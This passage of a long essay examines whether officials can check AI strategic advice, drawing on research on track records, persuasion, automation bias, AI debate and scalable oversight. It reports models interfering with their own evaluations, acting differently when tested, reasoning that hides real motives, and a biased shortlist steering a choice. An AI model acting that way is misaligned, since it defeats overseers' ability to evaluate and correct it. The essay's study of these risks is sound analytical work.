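Even a 1% rate of bad failures is not especially low. A government that adopts one strategy a month from an adviser with that rate has a 70% chance of at least one bad failure within ten years.

The 25-year estimate also depends on knowing each result at once. If a ministry launched a ten-year strategy every month, the last of the 299 results would arrive about 35 years after the first launch. No country launches industrial policies that often. Several countries could pool their results, but countries that follow the same system through the same recession do not provide independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group with shared conditions and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within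 a group. With 300 strategies in ten groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 300 strategies then provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.6%.

A track record also belongs to a particular model, and AI developers keep replacing their models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, no model gets past the first row of the table. An older model's record is some evidence about its successor, since the same company built both with similar methods, but the record isn't enough to determine how strong that evidence is. Anthropic also told investors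 that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, which may come to light only after deployment and a serious incident.

Even if the model stays the same, its track record can be a poor guide when conditions change. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It steered KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, and human experts learned to do the same. KataGo's record against normal opponents was accurate but did not reveal this weakness. Similarly, an AI system that has planned well through ten quiet years may misjudge the situation when a trading partner closes its ports.

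A developer can run thousands of simulated strategies in a week, but the results are useful only if the simulation resembles the world and the model behaves in it as it would outside. Anthropic's prospectus described models' awareness of testing as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently, even thousands of successful tests don't show how it will behave for its users.

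Track records work better for problems that are numerous, quick to settle and clear in outcome. Suppose specialists pick 60 of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts at random, read them thoroughly and find no serious errors. If they would have noticed any such error, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the unformalised manuscripts contain one. A few months of this work would give them as much confidence as a five-year record of monthly strategies.

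### Four reasons why judgement fails

The most obvious reason a strategy can be hard to evaluate is complexity, which the economist Joshua Gans formalises in *AI as Strategist* (2025). Gans asks what would follow if an AI system took charge of an organisation's strategy. His model starts from the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". Such a strategy leaves out most of the detail and fixes only what the other decisions need in order to fit together.

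In the model, an organisation makes K connected decisions. For each decision k there is an unknown choice Tₖ that would be best if nothing else mattered, and the organisation earns αₖ if its actual choice dₖ matches it. It also earns γₖₗ when its choices on decisions k and l fit each other. Total revenue is

R = Σ αₖ · 1(dₖ = Tₖ) + Σ γₖₗ · 1(dₖ fits dₗ)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different decisions.

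Suppose the battery plan must choose a factory site and a port to expand. Judged separately, the best factory site is in the north and the best port is in the south, and each of these choices is worth 1 point. Having the factory and port close together adds 3 points. Choosing the best of each earns 2 points, while putting both in the north earns 1 + 3 = 4. Yet an official who examined only the port decision would correctly report that the ministry had picked the wrong port. With 20 decisions, a reviewer has to check 20 individual choices and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

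According to Van den Steen's theory, strategy is most valuable when decisions interact strongly, when they are irreversible and when uncertainty is high. Outsiders also find a strategy hardest to judge under these conditions. An organisation is therefore likely to want an AI strategist's help most when it is least able to check that help.

More time and more analysts can overcome a good deal of complexity, but they do little about slow feedback. However many economists the ministry hires, it cannot observe the lithium price of 2033 until that year. It can shorten the wait only by changing the strategy, for example by building one factory and checking the results before committing to five.

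Secrecy is the easiest cause to fix in principle. If a contract had required the dam's supplier to disclose its rainfall readings, the duty engineer could have judged the recommended figure that night.

The hardest cause to deal with is stated reasoning that does not reflect the real reasons. Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer would naturally look there. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers can rely on this reasoning. They gave models questions that contained hints to the answer and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39%. Those models are old, and the hints were artificial. But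 in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

How a model arrived at an argument matters when the argument leaves room for judgement. Nobody needs to know what led a model to a valid Lean proof, but an industrial policy involves judgement throughout. The battery plan's stated reasons may all be true while the plan omits the real reason for choosing a supplier or leaving out a cheaper option. In that case, neither more time nor full disclosure of the plan would help the official who reads it, because the plan itself is misleading.

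### Experts whom leaders could not check

The strongest objection is that leaders have always relied on experts they could not check. A president with a law degree cannot verify the physics of a nuclear warhead, and patients agree to surgery without being able to judge the surgeon's technique. If people can depend on experts this much and still keep control, it is hard to see why taking advice from an AI system should end it.

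In an April 2026 paper, Rost argues that theories of governance rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that governments and citizens have roughly similar minds. John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit defined freedom as a condition in which no one has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with others, which means that citizens must be able to recognise and contest such interference. Raz's account requires people to be able to assess an authority's record. According to Rost, none of this works if citizens cannot understand the authority's thinking.

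Central banks show how the assumption normally holds. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the bank's economists do, but they can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take back its powers. Rost calls this kind of knowledge gap bounded. With a superintelligent system, the gap would be radical, and the relationship could reverse, because the system would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

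Rost sets out six conditions for giving an artificial agent a role in government: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut it down, protection against domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. Rost considers each necessary but accepts that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly. A hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate would fail four of them for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, those of scope and resilience. The other two are that citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and that a permanent gap in ability would leave them exposed to domination. Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

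Rost also finds that safeguards which normally work independently start to fail together, because they all draw on the same capacity for oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that rival experts, courts and public records would each miss 30% of bad strategies. If their failures are independent, all three would miss only 2.7% of bad strategies (0.3³). But they could all miss the same 30% if they depend on the same people to recognise a bad strategy.

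A defender of the objection can reply that societies used rival experts, liability and records, and never depended on the president understanding physics or the patient understanding surgery. The patient gets a second opinion, the surgeon can lose her licence, and the hospital publishes its death rates. None of this requires the patient to understand medicine as well as the surgeon does, and most of it could apply to AI.

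A ministry can ask a second AI system or a team of human specialists to attack the first system's plan. That helps if the critic and the first system make different mistakes and somebody can tell which has the better argument. Experiments with AI critics and debates bear on both conditions. Liability makes bad advice expensive for whoever gives it, even if the recipient cannot recognise it as bad. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill from the US representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would make AI developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. But a court would still have to decide, perhaps ten years later, whether a battery plan was bad or merely unlucky, and it would need experts who could judge the plan. Keeping records runs into the problem of the 299 strategies.

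The reply is mostly right about AI systems that advise on problems human specialists still understand. The definition of evaluability allows for it, because k includes all the help a decision-maker can call on. Rost's argument concerns a superintelligent authority that does not exist, and control requires less than comparability. A reader with a proof checker can verify the work of a far more capable mathematician, and the check is just as reliable if the mathematician is a machine whose way of thinking nobody shares.

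The whole argument is complicated by the fact that governments have never been able to evaluate ten-year industrial policies very well, and no human economist has a record of 299 of them. If E was already low, an AI system may not have lowered it. But the ministry did have several economists who disagreed with one another, could be questioned at length and had often watched earlier plans fail. It loses that help if it stops employing them because the AI system's drafts are better, which is roughly what happened to the hospital minister. This does not require superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly think that control in general can become difficult with fairly limited systems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

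Even if an AI adviser built up a near-perfect record, the philosopher David Estlund would say that this does not establish who should decide. He calls the inference from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A ministry might reasonably follow such an adviser nearly every time and still keep the right to refuse its advice.

### Influence without formal authority

Keeping that right may give less protection than it appears to, if Gans's model is correct. In the model, each manager has a best guess about the decision she is responsible for and some level of confidence in that guess. A strategist, human or AI, investigates some of the decisions and announces what the organisation should do. The managers may disagree with the announcement, since reasonable people can disagree even when they have the same information. The strategist can get its way through control, if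 it has the power to make the decision, or through influence, if the managers believe it.

The strategist adds value by improving individual decisions and by getting the managers to coordinate. Formal control adds the most value when agreement is low and the strategist and managers differ widely in confidence. As the strategist becomes more credible, the managers follow without orders and formal control adds less. Gans assumes that AI's analysis is strongest, and most readily believed, in areas with plenty of data, so AI needs less formal authority in those areas.

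A warehouse manager with five years of sales figures will probably adopt the stock levels an AI system recommends without being told to. But if the system advises her to enter an unfamiliar foreign market, she may refuse unless her boss insists. Gans illustrates the problem with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android officer Data takes command of a ship. Data gives risky orders without fully explaining them, and a subordinate doubts them until seeing them work. Data might have avoided the conflict by explaining himself.

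The result means that an organisation chart is a poor guide to who shapes decisions. A company could reserve every decision for its managers while an AI system in effect makes most of them. That isn't necessarily a loss of control. Areas with plenty of data often have quick feedback too, so the warehouse manager may follow the system because she has watched its stock levels work every week for a year. But Gans's model tracks confidence and agreement, and a manager can be confident in a strategy she cannot judge.

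The risk is greatest when trust earned in one area carries over to another. If a system has managed stock very well, people may take seriously its plan to enter the foreign market, where there is no data and results will take six years to arrive. Gans recommends giving AI different authority for different kinds of decision and extending that authority gradually as the AI proves effective. Separating authority by kind of decision guards against this carry-over, but extending it gradually relies on a track record, with all the weaknesses that involves.

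Gans calls the paper a thought experiment. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains a formal model but no data on organisations. It deliberately caricatures AI as analytical and people as intuitive. That caricature fits a forecasting program better than a language model, which can argue fluently for entering any market. If people trust fluent arguments, AI may need little formal authority in judgement-heavy areas too, where people are least likely to notice that an argument is wrong.

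### Anthropic's warning to investors

The companies that build AI models are better equipped to judge them than any ministry, because they hold the training data, the test results and the models themselves. Their doubts therefore carry some weight. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, it warned, as Kornbluh quotes the filing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

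IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* paraphrases the same warning and gives the reasoning behind it. Models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with how developers evaluate, grade or oversee them, and some models assigned to assess others have also misbehaved. An evaluation could therefore be too favourable, and the company might release a model because of it. Anthropic's monitoring also does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

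Anthropic also identifies speed as a difficulty in the filing. Because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

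Companies have legal reasons to disclose everything that might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. "May deploy" means that Anthropic might do this, not that it already has. But a company selling shares also has a reason not to sound alarming. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and makes the company look more ordinary than it is.

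The warning is also about models rather than any particular strategy they propose. If Anthropic cannot verify how a model behaves, its customers should put less trust in the model's stated reasons and its record. They can still check a proof in Lean or replay a position in Go, because neither check depends on the model's good behaviour, but the economy ministry has no such check for its battery plan.

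## Whether people and AI critics catch bad AI advice

The economy ministry therefore has to rely on somebody objecting to the bad parts of its battery plan. A safe way to object and a person who has to answer help little if an official has found nothing to object to. If all her figures come from the system that wrote the plan, she may notice that two of them contradict each other, but she cannot discover that the lithium forecast is wrong. To find that out, she needs an independent source, such as a mining company's order book or a forecaster who has not seen the plan.

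She also needs an alternative plan that the system did not supply. The ministry has to do something about batteries, and criticism alone rarely defeats a plan when there is no other to replace it. An alternative from the same system may rest on the same wrong forecast.

Whether she speaks up depends on what it costs her. Let p be the probability, in her own estimate, that the plan is bad. Suppose that objecting to a good plan costs her C and that keeping quiet about a bad one costs her B. If she thinks only of her career, she objects when

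pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Keeping quiet about a bad plan usually does a reviewer little harm, because everyone else kept quiet too. If an unfounded objection would hurt her four times as much as silence about a bad plan, she will object only when she is more than 80% sure the plan is bad, even if nobody forbids dissent.

### Steering a choice that a person still makes

An AI system that gathers the evidence, lists the options and fills in a default can largely determine a decision even when officials make the final choice. Suppose ten towns could host the battery factory. The officials would rank all ten correctly if they studied them, but they ask the system for a shortlist of three. The system is biased towards the town they would rank sixth, perhaps because its training data contained more about that town, and it lists that town with the two they would rank eighth and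 ninth. The officials study all three carefully and correctly choose the sixth as the best of them.

With N options and k places on the shortlist, the system can bring about the choice of any option that the officials would rank r-th, as long as there are k − 1 worse ones to list beside it:

r ≤ N − k + 1

Here r can be as high as 8. The officials can be sure of avoiding only the two worst towns, even though they judge every town they see perfectly and the system has told them nothing false.

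Adding one town from outside the list helps a good deal. If the officials pick one of the seven unlisted towns at random, the chance that they prefer it to the sixth is 5 in 7, or about 71%. But they need their own evidence about the new town, because if the system also writes that report, it may mention the flood risk there and omit the sixth town's.

Making the system's recommendation the default makes it even harder to reject. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. An official who opens a form with the sixth town already filled in has to do extra work to change it, and probably has to explain why.

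### Winning the argument with more facts

An AI adviser may also be more persuasive than the people who object to its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and the best could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

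Much of the difference came from the volume of text the AI systems produced. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Some of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this made no statistically significant difference. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

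An official who argues in writing against an AI system's plan is in much the same position as those debaters. A ministry could limit both sides to two pages, as courts limit the length of briefs. The experiment tested chats rather than plans, but a page limit would be easy to try.

Checking the facts would probably help less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and others found that filling messages with facts increased an AI's persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual. In that study, the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims. But the chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) persuaded people even though 95.7% of its claims scored above the researchers' accuracy threshold. A fact-checker would have passed nearly all of those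 claims, even if together they made a one-sided case.

In the same experiment, people were harder to persuade once they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Disclosing the intent to persuade suits political chatbots better than shortlists. A list of three towns does not look like persuasion, and a supplier that doesn't know the list is biased has no such intent to disclose.

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues heard one side for a quarter of an hour, and the policies had no right answer, so the results do not show that AI can talk a competent official into a bad plan. But AI influenced actions as well as opinions. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

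### How often people reject wrong advice

Researchers can test more directly whether people challenge advice by giving them wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the suggestion was right or wrong was random.

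The estimated chance of switching answers after an AI suggestion was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI encourages people to over-rely on it. But these estimates count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how readily people follow advice rather than how often it misleads them.

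In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. After adjusting for skill at the task and other differences, they estimated that the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following a wrong AI suggestion in the easier rounds, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets rejected correct suggestions about as often as the comparison group did.

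Training may explain this result, since West Point trains its cadets to work with AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the public did, so either of these differences could have contributed.

People did much worse in three experiments at the Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave 1,372 people short puzzles that tempt the reader into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right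 answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half its answers were wrong.

The score h − a summarises how well those who consulted the chatbot could tell its good answers from its bad ones:

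| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers overridden (h) | Right answers overridden (a) | h − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.129 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.057 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.049 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.076 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 0.345 |

Under the time limit, people overrode the AI's right answers slightly more often than its wrong ones, but the limit had no statistically significant effect on their ability to tell the two apart. People clearly improved when Shaw and Nave gave them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer they gave and immediately told them whether they were right, but they still followed most of the AI's wrong answers. Because the payment and feedback came together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.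 A ministry could pay its officials for accuracy, but it could not immediately tell them whether a ten-year plan was right.

Relying on the chatbot was reasonable. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, those with access solve 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p) of the puzzles, which is more than the 0.458 solved without it when p is above about 36%. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. But someone who follows a system because it is usually right will not catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

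People followed about 80% of the wrong answers in the first puzzle experiment, far more than in the aircraft task. One possible reason is that everyone in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had an alternative to it, while the puzzle solvers could consult the chatbot before working out an answer of their own. Other possible reasons are that people who consulted the chatbot may already have been stuck, and that it gave explanations for its wrong answers. A ministry could still have its economists write down their own forecast before they open the AI system's, since doing so has little downside.

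Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the puzzle results as important for anyone who manages people. That may be right, but a manager usually knows more about her business than a volunteer knows about trick puzzles, and she has more than a few minutes to think.

### When a human reviewer makes the decision worse

A person who rejects bad advice may reject good advice too, so adding a reviewer can make decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

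The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

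Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and the results varied widely between experiments. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

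The 2024 analysis found no reliable effect of showing people an explanation of the AI's advice. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. A good explanation may just lead people to accept more right answers, so this does not show that explanations help them reject wrong ones. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was also associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory.

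These results are awkward for anyone who wants to keep human control. As AI systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a manager who cares about accuracy will have a reason to remove the human reviewer. But a reviewer who lowers accuracy by four points on routine cases may still be worth having if she stops one disastrous decision a year, which an average over short tasks would barely reflect.

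### Losing the skill to object

Experts who challenge AI advice often rely on their own skill as independent evidence, and that skill may fade if they stop using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). According to the review, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

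The study compared two periods without a control group, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial in Norway, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found more with AI, but their later results without it did not differ reliably from their initial results.

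The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors through all three phases, but its result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with an interval from a 47% fall to an 11% fall, so the two ranges overlap. Most of the Norwegian doctors also used AI for only about 100 examinations each, or a few hundred at most. These studies don't show what ten years of daily use would do, or whether forecasters lose skill at the same rate as doctors.

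### Critiques and debates between AI systems

Other AI systems can help people catch errors in AI advice. In a critique, a second model reads the first one's work and lists possible errors, and a person checks each item. This helps when an error is easier to confirm than to find. For example, an official might never notice that page 212 of a plan counts one power station twice, but she can confirm it in five minutes once the critique points it out.

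In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people checking summaries of texts found about 50% more flaws when they saw AI-written critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Human review may have helped here because programmers can check a reported bug.

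*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a more elaborate procedure, in which two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing in front of a human judge. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Suppose one system claims the new power line will be ready by 2029. The other replies that this assumes a permit by next spring. The first insists that the permit is on schedule, and the second points to the permit office's register, which shows that nobody has applied. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the register, without assessing the whole plan.

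The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues showed mathematically that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very large class of problems, including many with no short proof. Real debaters and judges are not perfect, so it is unclear how well this result holds in practice.

In several experiments, debaters argued about what happened in a long story that they could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after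 a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That seems to conflict with the worry about persuasive AI, but participants in the persuasion experiments heard only one side. If two debaters are equally able and one is right, greater skill on both sides may help the one who is right more than the one who is wrong.

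The story experiments suit debate unusually well because debaters could quote the text and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate still did better than hearing one adviser who might be arguing for either side. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The economy ministry's question is closer to those tasks, because the debaters have no text to quote that gives the lithium price in 2033. The models in all these experiments are old by now, and both debaters and judges have improved since.

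### Weaker judges and shared mistakes

A judge who can follow today's debates may not be able to follow those of much stronger systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 10 points in 11 games. They measured how well models of different general ability played each side of four oversight games. The games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a weakness that one player had hidden in computer code, and a war game.

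Engels and colleagues used the results to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but each added step can also fail. If four steps each work 85% of the time and their failures are independent, all four succeed only 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. A larger gap lowered the estimates further. These estimates come from a model of four artificial games and are not forecasts for any real system, but the differences between the games suggest that success in debate may not carry over to other kinds of oversight.

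A critic also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the adviser. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. The ministry should therefore choose a critic from a different developer, but that may not be enough, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

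If the critic disagrees with the adviser, somebody has to decide which to believe. Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans are bad, and that the critic objects to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. It then objects to 8 bad plans and 18 good ones, so fewer than a third of its objections are justified. These objections are very useful to an official who can check them. An official who cannot check them could always side with the critic, which gives an h − a of 0.6 and is far better than accepting every plan. But she would then be surrendering to the critic instead of the adviser, because the critic would decide which plans go ahead.

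### From short tasks to institutions

Most of these experiments gave individuals a short task with a known answer, whereas a ministry judges a strategy over months and may never learn whether it was right. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 85% of the effects came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Such tasks cannot show whether people would notice that the best town was missing from the list. The aircraft experiments could detect when people followed wrong advice, but not when they failed to act because no advice came.

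Institutions might do better than individuals. Suppose that three officials review each recommendation separately, each overriding at the rates found in the first puzzle experiment, and that one objection blocks it. They would stop 1 − 0.798³ ≈ 49% of the wrong recommendations and 1 − 0.927³ ≈ 20% of the right ones, which raises h − a from 0.129 to about 0.29. This assumes that their judgements are independent, and much of the gain disappears if all three consult the same chatbot or if each assumes that the other two have read the annex.

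A ministry could test its own reviewers by having a small team plant errors in AI-written drafts, such as a wrong cost or a missing town. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. The team would count how many errors reviewers caught and how many of their warnings changed the draft before it reached the minister. This would also test whether the organisation acts on warnings, including those from a junior economist. But the team can plant only errors it understands, so it could not test whether reviewers catch flaws that appear only when ten years of choices combine.

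## When decisions come faster than an organisation can respond

Reviewers at the economy ministry might catch every planted error and still fail to stop a bad plan if their warning reaches the minister after she has signed the contracts. This is the other way AI can take control from people under Premise 4, by acting faster than their institution can respond.

An organisation's response time is the time it needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. The intervention window, W, is the time between the first observable sign of the problem and the point after which nobody can undo its consequences. The organisation can respond in time only if

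time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < W

Suppose the first odd rainfall reading at the dam above the town appears six hours before water would reach the houses. The duty engineer notices it after one hour, takes two hours to work out that the model leaves out melting snow, and spends half an hour convincing her director. Lowering the water through the gates then takes an hour. The whole response takes four and a half hours, leaving an hour and a half to spare. If the reading appears at night and nobody looks at the instruments for three and a half hours, the response takes seven hours and the town floods, even though everyone works as fast as before once the reading is noticed.

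Averages can hide this risk. Suppose the river authority usually needs 4.5 hours but needs 8 on one night in ten. Its average of 4.85 hours is well inside the window, but the authority still responds too late one night in ten.

Understanding a problem can take much longer than noticing it. Engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. People can sometimes act before they understand a problem, but only if they have an action that is safe whatever the cause. A factory can usually stop its machines, but a hospital must keep treating patients while it investigates its triage software.

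A system's speed matters only relative to the time people have to correct its decisions. A spam filter acts instantly, but its users have weeks to recover a message it wrongly removed.

Even infrequent decisions can cause lasting damage before a legislature responds. Suppose that software advises a coastal town each month on how much groundwater to pump, and recommends slightly too much. Eight years after the first salty reading, salt water reaches the wells and ruins them for decades. The town takes three years to be sure of the trend and two to commission a study and argue about it. Parliament takes three more to pass a pumping law, and a pipeline from elsewhere takes another year to build. The response takes nine years in total, so it is complete a year after the wells are ruined.

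### Fast actions, many decisions and changing systems

People use "speed" for three different rates: how fast a system acts, how many decisions it makes in a given time, and how fast the system itself changes. An airbag inflates in about 30 milliseconds, but most airbags never inflate. A bank's lending system may spend a day on each application and still handle 2,000 a day. A ministry's chatbot may answer only a few questions a week but run on a new model every two months, so what officials learn about its mistakes in spring may be out of date by autumn.

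The remedies differ too. More reviewers would help the bank but not the driver, who has no time to consult anyone. The ministry's officials have plenty of time to read each answer, but they need to retest the chatbot whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

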